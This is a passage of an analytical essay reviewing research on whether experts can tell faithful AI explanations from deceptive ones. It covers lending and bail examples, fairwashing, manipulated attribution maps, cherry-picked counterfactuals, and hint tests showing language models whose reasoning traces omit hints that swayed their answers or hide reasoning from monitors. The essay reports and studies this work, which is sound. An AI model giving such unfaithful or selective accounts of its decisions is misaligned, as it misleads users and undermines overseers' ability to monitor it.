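Schneider and colleagues tested people on film reviews, which require little expertise. They avoided their set of scientific abstracts because the general public often doesn't know the terms. Participants still agreed almost as much with switched labels as with the model's own.

Part of this is due to the model's own errors. It classified about 87% of reviews correctly, so around 13% of the switched labels should have been right by accident. If the model had the same error rate on the reviews in the user study, correcting for it would increase the difference in average agreement from 0.16 to about 0.22 points, which is still small.

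Carelessness is a more likely explanation. Schneider and colleagues removed people who spent less than five seconds per question and people who gave the same answer 25 times. But five seconds is too short to read most film reviews, so some of the remaining participants may have looked only at the highlighted words. Those words supported the label, because the researchers used the explanation method's real output for whichever label they showed. A review with a few compliments and one complaint can supply highlights for either label.

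The highlights may have made the false labels more convincing, but the experiment can't show this, because every participant saw explanations. A group that saw only the labels might have agreed with the switched ones just as often.

The researchers conclude that people can detect deception collectively even if most individuals are often fooled. The average of 3,500 ratings does show a difference that one person's rating would not, but a bank's letter usually has only one reader, so there are no other ratings to average.

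In another experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who knew something about a claim reported relying more on their own knowledge, but they agreed with the AI system as often as others did. This is little evidence about experts, because participants were unfamiliar with the claims 58% of the time and had full knowledge of them only 2.5% of the time. How often people agree with an AI is also a poor measure of whether they detect deception. If the AI is right half the time, a perfect expert would agree with it on 50% of claims, and someone tossing a coin would agree about as often.

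### Experts and novices

The few direct comparisons of experts with novices show that experts resist wrong advice better but don't always make better decisions overall. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the tutoring decisions of experienced tutors with those of people who had never tutored. The novices followed the AI's suggestions more often, which made them more accurate overall, though they also accepted more of its mistakes. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions.

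Someone who is better at detecting mistakes can still have a lower accuracy score. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A novice who accepts everything is 90% accurate, but catches none of the ten mistakes and has a J of 0. An expert who catches eight of them but also rejects 15 right suggestions is only 83% accurate, with a J of about 0.63. If the AI were wrong half the time, the expert would be far more accurate than the novice. The tutors' greater resistance to mistakes could mean that they were like this expert, or just that they were more sceptical of everything.

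Written reasons had a similar effect to inexperience. They made people in the tutoring study more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to reject wrong ones.

False explanations seem to harm novices more than experts. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people identified birds with the help of an AI. Some of the AI's explanations were deliberately wrong and did not fit the picture, and these lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In a similar experiment on architectural styles, wrong explanations also left people worse at the task when they later worked without the AI, perhaps because they had learned false rules for recognizing a style.

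Both experiments measured whether people got the answer right, and domain knowledge should help most with that. A birdwatcher who recognizes that the AI's label is wrong still doesn't know how the AI arrived at it.

### When an explanation makes the answer checkable

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a general account of these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Describing the AI's reasoning is not enough, and most explanations don't make verification much easier.

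For example, suppose an AI tells you that 8,051 is not a prime number. If it explains that 8,051 = 83 × 97, you can multiply the two numbers and be certain the answer is right, even if you couldn't have found them yourself. If it explains that most numbers of this size are not prime, the reason is true and relevant, but you still don't know whether the answer is right.

Palod and colleagues chose such hard problems with this argument in mind, since people who can solve a problem themselves can ignore the explanation. People who saw only the answer and said they knew it were 80% accurate, which fits Fok and Weld's account because these people already had a way to verify the answer.

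The participants who couldn't solve the problem are a partial counterexample, because the explanations seem to have helped them a little even though they couldn't fully verify the answer. Checkability may therefore be a matter of degree. A reader who can check three steps out of ten will catch some mistakes but miss any in the other seven.

This also suggests a limit to two-sided explanations. In one of the paper's examples, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A reader who knows calculus can dismiss the list, but to everyone else it looks like a reason for doubt, and it would look much the same if the answer were wrong.

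Sources are easier to check than arguments. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This is what Fok and Weld's argument would predict, since a reader can open a source or compare two statements without being an expert.

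*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), which approaches the problem through decision theory, cites a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions overall. Because this result is an average, explanations may still help in the minority of tasks where they let people check the answer.

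Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reader who sees everything the model sees, and who also knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome. In effect, she has perfect domain knowledge. Let R be the average value of her decisions, X the facts of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation adds nothing, because it is calculated from the facts and the prediction, and she already has both.

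Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test. A biopsy that finds a disease is worth 1, one that finds nothing is worth 0, and not ordering one is worth 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and that 70% of these patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. Without the X-rays, the best policy is never to order a biopsy, which is worth 0.5 per patient. With them, the doctor orders a biopsy only for patients with a shadow, which is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 per patient, a gain of 0.1. Using real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated the gain from the full information at about 0.12.

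When an AI circles the shadow, the ideal doctor learns nothing new, because she has already seen it and knows what it means. A doctor who tends to overlook shadows could gain up to 0.1 per patient from the circle. But she could also lose from a false circle around healthy tissue, which the ideal doctor would dismiss at once. An honest explanation can help largely the same people that a false one can mislead.

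Guo and colleagues also measured how much several kinds of explanation would help an ideal reader who saw nothing else. Similar past cases helped more than feature attributions, but every kind helped much less than the facts of the case. A reader who studies only the explanation therefore misses most of the information she could have used.

The loan applicant can't always check the facts instead, because she doesn't have all the data the model uses. If her letter cites a missed payment reported by a credit agency, she can't confirm that from her own form, however much she knows about lending. The broker can tell her that a missed payment is a common reason for refusal, but she has to ask for her credit record to find out whether the agency really reported one.

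## Why can an expert in the subject be misled about how the system decided?

Suppose the mortgage broker reads the refused applicant's letter and agrees with all of it. Her income is low for the loan she requested, lenders often refuse people for that reason, and he would have advised her to ask for less. He still doesn't know whether this is why the bank's model refused her, because he can judge what the letter implies about lending but has never seen the software.

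### The subject and the system

The argument that his expertise isn't enough goes like this:

1. Knowledge of lending lets the broker test claims about lending, such as which incomes support a given loan and which grounds for refusal are legal.
2. "The model refused you because of your income" is a claim about the model. Whether it is true depends on what the model computed.
3. As in the bouncer problem, one model might refuse her for her income and another for her religion. The facts about lending are the same whichever model the bank uses.
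4. Those facts therefore can't tell the broker which model refused her, and a letter that blames her income will seem equally sensible to him in both cases.

The argument holds only if both models are realistic possibilities. If she had asked for fifty times her income, almost any lending model would have refused her for that reason alone, and the broker could be fairly confident in the letter. His knowledge helps least in ordinary cases, where a refusal is unsurprising and could have several causes.

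The table shows what he can and can't tell apart.

| | The broker finds the reason sensible | The broker finds the reason absurd |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used it** | The letter blames a low income, and the model refused her because of her income. | The letter blames the fact that she applied on a Tuesday, and the model really does treat Tuesdays as risky. |
| **The model did not use it** | The letter blames a low income, but the model refused her because of her religion. | The letter blames the Tuesday, but the model refused her because of her religion. |

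Someone who knows lending can tell the left column from the right because the columns differ in plausibility, but the top and bottom rows differ in faithfulness.

### Reasons that no competent system would use

The broker might object that he knows what lending models are like. If a letter said the bank refused someone for applying on a Tuesday, he would know something was wrong, because no competent bank does that. Competent banks do consider income, so a letter that cites income is probably true, though perhaps incomplete.

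This objection is reasonable, and expertise does help somewhat. But the broker is now relying on general knowledge of lending models, which is a modest form of system knowledge. He can't use it to learn what else this particular model used.

The broker also assumes that the model is competent. A model can pick up an accidental pattern in its training data, so an absurd reason may be an honest description of a bad model. A deceptive bank can choose which reasons to give and has no motive to give absurd ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of honest letters give an absurd reason because the model used it, and only 1% of deceptive letters give one. If the broker flags every absurd letter as deceptive, his J is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, slightly worse than guessing. He would still be right to complain about the letters he flags, because the models behind them are faulty.

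### Law students and a bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether people who know a subject can be misled in this way. The subject was bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 claimed in-depth knowledge of these decisions and 31 claimed some familiarity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should ignore. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored those other two facts. It was about 83% accurate at predicting which defendants would flee or commit another crime.

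They also produced three explanations, each a short set of if-then rules that imitates the model. They measured each explanation's fidelity, the share of defendants for whom its rules and the model give the same prediction. (Schneider and colleagues use "explanation fidelity" for a different measure.) In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

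| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups of students judged the same model. Hardly any of them trusted it when the rules they saw included race and gender, but most did when the rules left these out. Their written reasons also referred mainly to whether these two features appeared. The students applied their knowledge of the law correctly to the rules they saw, but two of the groups saw rules that hid the model's use of race and gender.

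Each of the three explanations reproduces more than 97% of the model's predictions, but none lists the model's features correctly. Explanation 2 has the highest fidelity, yet it includes the jail and court records, which the model never used.

Each group had only about ten people. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be a plausible accident, but the difference between 70% and 88% comes down to one or two people. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that naming the features people want to see increases trust further, but the experiment is too small to show this. The participants were also students, not judges, and the researchers had tailored the explanations to these same students' opinions. A real company would have to guess what its readers wanted, although this isn't difficult for race and gender.

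The experiment can't show how well the students detect deception, because it included no fair model. If a bail system had consisted of the rules in explanation 3, an honest company would have shown people exactly those rules, so it would be unfair to call the students who trusted them careless. The students had also read a warning that the explanations were only correlational, meaning the listed features predict the model's output but may not cause it. This accurate warning would also have applied to an honest summary.

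Six other students could ask questions about the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to measure an effect, and this approach also requires a tool that gives accurate answers.

### How an explanation can match every decision and name the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have a fidelity of 100% and still give the wrong reason. This can happen when a permitted feature carries the same information as a forbidden one. For example, if members of the two religions lived in entirely separate parts of a city, an applicant's postcode would reveal their religion. A bank could then use religion and claim to use postcodes, and its decisions on real applicants would never contradict that claim.

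Real features rarely match this closely, so they also prove a result for approximate matches. It limits how much fidelity an explanation must lose to look acceptable, meaning that it leaves out the forbidden features and includes the ones readers want. Three quantities matter:

- e is the error of the best explanation that may use any feature.
- r is the share of cases in which the best acceptable model disagrees with the original.
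- a is the extra error that comes from explaining this acceptable model with rules that are themselves acceptable.

There is then always an acceptable explanation with an error of at most e + 2r + a. If e is 1%, r is 2% and a is 1%, the total is 6%, so the bank can find an explanation that reads well and matches at least 94% of its decisions. The most important of the three quantities is r, which is small when the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the forbidden ones. This is common when a bank collects many details about each applicant.

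### Fairwashing with a simpler model

Companies often explain a complicated model by training a simple one to imitate it and publishing the simple one. This is not dishonest in itself, but many simple models may imitate the original about equally well, and some of them treat different groups more equally than the original does. Choosing one of these to make the original look fair is called fairwashing.

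Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how well such substitutes can fit. They trained several kinds of model on four public datasets, then looked for simple substitutes that were at most half as unfair by one of four measures. The table shows results for one type of substitute, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The gap is the difference between two groups in how often the original models made a positive prediction.

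| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in the original models | Fidelity of substitutes at most half as unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Response to bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| Reoffending within two years | African-American and Caucasian | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit card default | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

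An expert who reads one of these substitutes sees a short formula that uses familiar features and treats both groups fairly evenly. He can judge whether the formula would be a good way to make the decision, but the company uses something else to make it.

Some rows are less alarming than others. The credit card models had a gap of only two or three points, so there was little to hide. The reoffending models had the largest gap but also the lowest guaranteed fidelity, so a substitute might disagree with the original on almost one person in five.

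Hiding a gap in approval rates lowers an explanation's fidelity, but the loss can be small. Suppose a bank's model approves 40 of 100 applicants of religion A (40%) and 540 of 900 applicants of religion B (60%). The bank then publishes a rule that matches the model except that it would approve 20 more applicants of religion A. This rule has no gap, yet its fidelity is 98% because it differs from the model on only 20 of the 1,000 decisions. If each religion had 500 applicants, removing the same gap would mean changing 100 decisions and fidelity would fall to 90%, so discrimination is easiest to hide when it is against a small minority.

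Each of those 20 people has a refusal letter and could see that the published rule would have approved her. That would be a good reason to complain, but it wouldn't prove deception, because an honest summary also fails to match some of the system's decisions.

### New people and new models

Aïvodji and colleagues tested whether a substitute built to satisfy one group of complainants would also work for another. They built each substitute on one set of people and measured its fidelity and unfairness on a different set. Both measures were similar for the new people in most cases. A bank could therefore publish one misleading rule and use it to justify refusals it hasn't made yet.

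They also tested whether a substitute would still work if the model changed, since companies update their models regularly. In one example, a substitute for a neural network trained on the income data matched 95% of the network's predictions. It also matched 93% to 95% of the predictions made by three other types of model.

This example is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers required the substitute's unfairness to be no more than 0.05 on a measure called predictive equality, which compares how often a model wrongly makes a positive prediction for each group. The original network already scored about 0.06, so the substitute only had to appear about 0.01 less unfair. The four models had also learned from the same data and were about equally accurate, so we should expect a rule that imitates one of them to imitate the others fairly well. The broader conclusion that good fidelity doesn't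 show an explanation is honest still holds without this example. Other ways an auditor might catch fairwashing depend on what access the auditor has.

### Explanation maps that can show almost anything

A bank may also keep the explanation method and change the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) studies feature attributions, which it calls explanation maps. For an image, the map usually appears as highlighted pixels. A radiologist might see highlights over a tumour and conclude that the model had found it.

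A mathematical proof shows that, for any classifier, someone can build another that gives the same output for all real data but has an almost completely different explanation map, chosen in advance. Both classifiers make the same mistakes on real data, so no test of accuracy on real cases can tell them apart.

The theorem relies on real data occupying only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static. Training and testing determine how a model behaves on realistic images but place almost no constraint on how it behaves on other inputs. Many explanation methods measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and most of these changes lead away from realistic images. The resulting scores may correctly describe how the model would treat inputs that never occur while revealing very little about how it treats real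 images.

The theorem bounds the difference between the chosen map and the one the method produces. Let D be the number of inputs and d the number of independent ways in which real data varies. Once the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average squared difference between the two maps is at most d/D. With 1,000 pixels and 20 kinds of variation, this limit is 0.02, so the typical score is within about 0.14 of the chosen one.

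The same formula shows that the theorem guarantees practically nothing when most features vary independently. A loan application might have 20 features, of which 15 vary independently, making the limit 0.75. Loan models can still be given misleading maps, though. In one example, a lender's model relies almost entirely on gender and hardly at all on income. Anders and colleagues add the tax each applicant pays, which they assume is always 40% of income. A second model with this extra input makes exactly the same decisions, but its map gives by far the highest scores to income and tax. Those two scores cancel out for every real applicant, so the small score for gender still settles the outcome.

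An accountant who saw the numbers might notice the cancellation, because he knows how tax relates to income, but he couldn't notice it if the lender reported only that "financial factors" had the highest scores.

In experiments with image classifiers, the researchers trained models whose maps showed the number 42 whatever was in the picture. The maps' similarity to this target was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and the models' accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The proof covers three widely used methods, but not every possible one. The researchers also propose a more robust method, which keeps only the part of a map that corresponds to variation in real data. Under that method, the lender's honest and manipulated models have the same map. But it requires access to the model and a good sample of data, which neither the applicant nor her broker has.

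*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites this theorem as proof that no explanation method of a certain broad kind can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The theorem doesn't establish that much. But the survey also makes the useful point that experts who look only at results can miss unequal treatment. Two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute may both be approved, even though the model penalized one of them more heavily for her debts. Comparing outcomes would not reveal that difference, which might matter to her next application.

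Popoola and Sheppard propose that explanations are fair when people with the same relevant features receive the same explanations, whatever group they belong to. A bank that tells every rejected applicant that income was the reason would pass this test, whatever its model does. Popoola and Sheppard accept that a fair explanation doesn't imply a fair model, and conclude that explanations produced after the fact can never certify that a model reasons fairly.

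### Language models that explain themselves

An expert can check the physics or the law in every step of a language model's reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, but this doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The argument in the trace may be valid even if something else led the model to give that answer.

Researchers can find some of the influences that a trace leaves out by planting one themselves:

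1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a sentence claiming that a professor favours option C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of influenced answers whose explanations acknowledge the hint. Identifying the influenced answers takes at least two runs of the model, one without the hint and one with it. The same kind of comparison revealed the effect of religion on the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied. Someone who has only the explanation from the run with the hint can't tell whether the answer would have been different without it, and may not even know there was a hint.

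Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the right answers, and found that models followed the cues but gave other reasons. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to produce long reasoning traces. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Traces that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

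### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released around the beginning of 2026. He used 498 questions, ranging from professional exams to graduate-level science, and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Models changed their answers to match a hint added as text 10,276 times, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

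These figures come from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which classified each trace by whether it showed that the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a procedure that treated any keyword match as sufficient and sent the remaining traces to three other models. The two procedures often gave different results for the same trace.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the alternative |
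|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree most over the professor. A trace might mention him and then present an independent argument for his answer. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 may classify the trace as not acknowledging any reliance on him. Claude Sonnet 4's standard is closer to what a reader needs, since a passing mention of the professor wouldn't tell her that he had determined the answer.

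The rates depend so much on the judge that a single rate means little by itself. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and first with the alternative judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study but 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The difference is not evidence that models became more honest.

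The test also counts accidental changes as influence. One of the six hints added no text and only moved the hinted option to the top of the list, and 186 of the 5,976 answers then changed to that option. If as many answers changed by accident after the claim about an earlier answer, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, and a trace that didn't mention the hint in those cases would have left nothing out.

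### What the user gets to see

The trace is often longer than what the user reads. Young searched the traces and final answers separately for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

Young takes this gap as a sign that models recognize the hints' influence and systematically suppress it. A keyword count can't establish that, because a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a letter and a sentence or two, which is too short to mention most things. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually has no sign that a hint influenced it.

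A specialist could still have caught many of these answers, because every hint pointed to a wrong option. She would have noticed that the answer was wrong without learning why the model gave it. A misleading explanation is harder to detect when the hint points to the right option, because the answer and the argument for it may both be correct. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern is general, explanations are least faithful when the answer is right and an expert has no reason to object.

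### What the hint test leaves open

If researchers plant a hint that changes a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, that is good evidence of an omission. A mention of the hint is much weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because the model may have left out other influences that nobody was testing for. Even a score of 100% would therefore show only that the model mentioned the hints in the test.

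Other researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models can still reach the correct answer after such changes, which suggests that the written steps didn't produce it. The paper also reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. The objection is fair, but it weakens claims that an explanation is faithful more than claims that it isn't, because inconsistent outputs can reveal a false account, while consistent outputs could come from many different internal processes.

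Looking inside the model can help show how it decided. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote its reasoning did about as well as another language model that read the whole reasoning trace, and probes applied afterward did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues also use the model's internal computation, and try to show where the written reasoning begins to diverge from it. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which chatbot users don't have.

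Reasoning traces can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that even an imperfect trace can help people monitor a model, as long as it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour. But there is evidence that models can sometimes hide parts of their reasoning from the people or programs that read the trace.

### Whether readers notice a false account

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tested how people respond when a language model gives a deliberately false explanation of its reasoning. They asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who needs a headline for an article. Participants saw headlines suggested by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier language models, with several kinds of explanation. The researchers had instructed the models to make some of these explanations false.

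When participants rated each reply by itself, they trusted replies with false explanations about as much as the others. The average trust rating was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly by type of reply (p = 0.60).

Choosing a headline has no single correct answer, so knowledge of the subject could hardly have exposed the false explanations. The task is therefore a good test of whether people can recognize a false account by reading it, and there is little sign that they could. But a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the ratings were equal. It is also unclear how much the explanations differed, because Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the model's ordinary explanations reflected its reasoning. Those may have been unfaithful too.

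When participants ranked the replies side by side, they did place the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that people may be able to identify misleading replies when they have others to compare them with. But participants still ranked replies with a false explanation above replies that gave no reasons and only claimed to have thought carefully.

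## Can an explanation mislead when every statement in it is true?

A selective explanation misleads only through what it omits. Every statement in it is true, so nobody can refute it the way someone with access to the language models could in principle have refuted their false accounts of how they chose a headline.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a lender whose model uses income, gender and years worked. The model rejects Alice, and Bob truthfully tells her that it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and receives the loan. Bob never mentions that the model would also have accepted her the first time if she had been male.

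Alice's success makes the omission harder to notice, because it confirms the advice without suggesting that a man with her income and record could have got the loan two years earlier. Bob didn't claim that gender was irrelevant, but Alice may well have inferred it, because people who ask for reasons expect to hear the important ones.

Even true advice can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* points out that if many applicants follow the same advice, the lender may refit its model to their changed data and reject them again. Alice would then have had grounds to complain about the advice, but she still wouldn't have known about gender.

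### Why one decision has many true explanations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income, five points for every year in their job, and 15 points for belonging to religion B. It approves anyone with at least 60 points. The refused applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for three years and belongs to religion A, so she has 45 points. All of these statements are true:

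- She would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.
- She would have got it with three more years in her job.
- She would have got it with £5,000 more and two more years.
- She would have got it as a member of religion B.

The model only adds up points, so nothing in it marks one of these as the real reason. Many other combinations also reach 60, and there are more to choose from when the model has more features. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual in a version of the German Credit data with 20 features.

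Programs that search for counterfactuals can also report different ones for the same person. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, applied ten such programs to a 26-year-old widow in US census data, whose income a model had predicted to be below $50,000. Of the nine that found a counterfactual, two changed her sex, four changed her race, and three changed neither. A lender with a similar model could use one of those last three programs to keep sex and race out of its rejection letter without stating anything false.

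Brughmans and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 datasets, producing 192,000 explanations. For one type of model, an average of 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one program's counterfactual. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a counterfactual that changes two features out of 20 already omits 90% of them, and many of the omitted features may have had no influence. The measure also considers each feature separately, so it doesn't show how often a lender could leave out sex, race and marital status all at once.

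Feature attributions also depend on a choice, because SHAP compares an applicant with a reference group. Suppose that half of the bank's applicants belong to religion B, so the average applicant gets 7.5 points for religion. The refused applicant belongs to religion A and gets none. Her religion therefore contributes 7.5 points towards refusal if she is compared with all applicants, but zero if she is compared only with other members of religion A. Both calculations are correct. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with a constructed dataset, in which changing the reference group moves almost the whole attribution from one feature to another.

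According to Brughmans and colleagues, *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) identifies six stages at which an explainer can influence the result: the training data, the model, the test data, the explanation method, the method's settings, and the choice among repeated runs.

### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking using three things:

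1. The admissible set contains every explanation that the lender's chosen models and methods can produce for this applicant.
2. A measure of quality gives each of these explanations a score, such as the number of features it changes.
3. A ranking orders the explanations by score, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

An explanation is cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first. In the paper's worked example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Each of the five candidate explanations below describes a change that would have led to approval. The last two columns give each explanation's score and rank on two measures.

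| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 (1st) | 1.044 (2nd) |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 (2nd) | 1.500 (4th) |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 (3rd) | 1.025 (1st) |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 (4th) | 1.470 (3rd) |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 (5th) | 1.803 (5th) |

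If the lender's measure is the number of features changed, candidate 1 ranks first, and reporting any other candidate is cherry-picking. A lender who wants to hide the role of gender has to report candidate 2 or 3. (The paper has him choose candidate 4, but that one changes gender too.)

### Choosing the measure afterwards

The lender can still make candidate 3 rank first by claiming to always report the candidate closest to the applicant. To calculate distance, Hinns and colleagues divide each change in income or age by that feature's range in the example (€10,000 for income and five years for age) and count a change of gender or job type as 1. Candidate 3 changes income by 0.1, job type by 1 and age by 0.2, so its distance is √(0.01 + 1 + 0.04) = 1.025. Candidate 1 changes income by 0.3 and gender by 1, so its distance is √(0.09 + 1) = 1.044.

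Distance is a standard measure, and it is useful here because it separates candidates 2, 3 and 4, which all change three features. An auditor who hears only about distance will find that the lender followed his rule. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance".

The lender can also choose how to scale changes in income, which few applicants would think to ask about. If he divided them by €50,000 instead of €10,000, the distances would be 1.002 for candidate 1 and 1.020 for candidate 3, and the explanation that mentions gender would rank first again.

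### What auditors can detect with different access

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on US census data with DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. A number called a seed fixes its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same result.

With full access to the procedure, the auditor has the lender's code, model, seeds and stated measure. In one example, the lender generated explanations for ten people with ten seeds each and claimed to report the closest. He had really avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor reran the code and found that some of the reported explanations were not the closest, so she caught him. (The printed formula for his hidden rule rewards explanations that change these features, but the text makes clear that he penalized them.)

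She did not catch him when he claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes. Many explanations tie on this measure, and for all ten people, no alternative had fewer changes than the one he chose. When the test covered 100 people, eight of his explanations had more changes than the best available. If 8% of cases reveal a lender's deception, an audit of ten independent cases has about a 43% chance of finding none (0.92¹⁰), and an auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

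With partial access, the auditor might know the method but not the seeds, so she can only check whether the reported explanations look worse than usual. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, each time with and without a ban on changing sensitive features. This gave 100 pairs of runs, all on the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so a ban can keep it from making unnecessary changes. Changing the seeds also affected two other measures, closeness to the applicant and realism, at least as much as the restriction did.

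Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from others. This slightly overstates the result, because the restricted run changed more features in most pairs. Someone who saw both runs of a pair, and knew that one was restricted, could identify the restricted run about 75% of the time. A real auditor sees only one run, so they can't make this comparison.

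She could also count how often each feature appears, which none of these quality measures does. If unrestricted runs would mention sex in 5% of letters, the chance that an honest lender would send 100 independent letters without mentioning it is about 0.6%. But she would need to know roughly how often unrestricted runs mention each feature, and the lender could reply that he never suggests a change of sex because nobody would find it useful.

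An auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking unless something limits which models, methods and measures the lender might have used. Without such limits, any explanation could have come from some combination of model and method. To clear the lender, the auditor would have to show that no better explanation existed, but she cannot list the alternatives.

A claim about the type of model can limit which explanations are consistent with it. Suppose a bank says that it uses a linear model, which gives each feature a fixed weight. In its letters, the bank tells rejected women to raise their income above €50,000 and rejected men to lower theirs below it. In a linear model, extra income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the letters can't all describe the model the bank claims to use. Applicants who pooled their letters could discover this without seeing any code.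 Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks often use linear models, but by custom rather than legal requirement.

### Why reproducing an explanation proves so little

An auditor who reruns the bank's code with the published seed and gets the same letter has confirmed that the procedure can produce that letter, but she can't tell from the rerun how many other letters the bank produced first and threw away.

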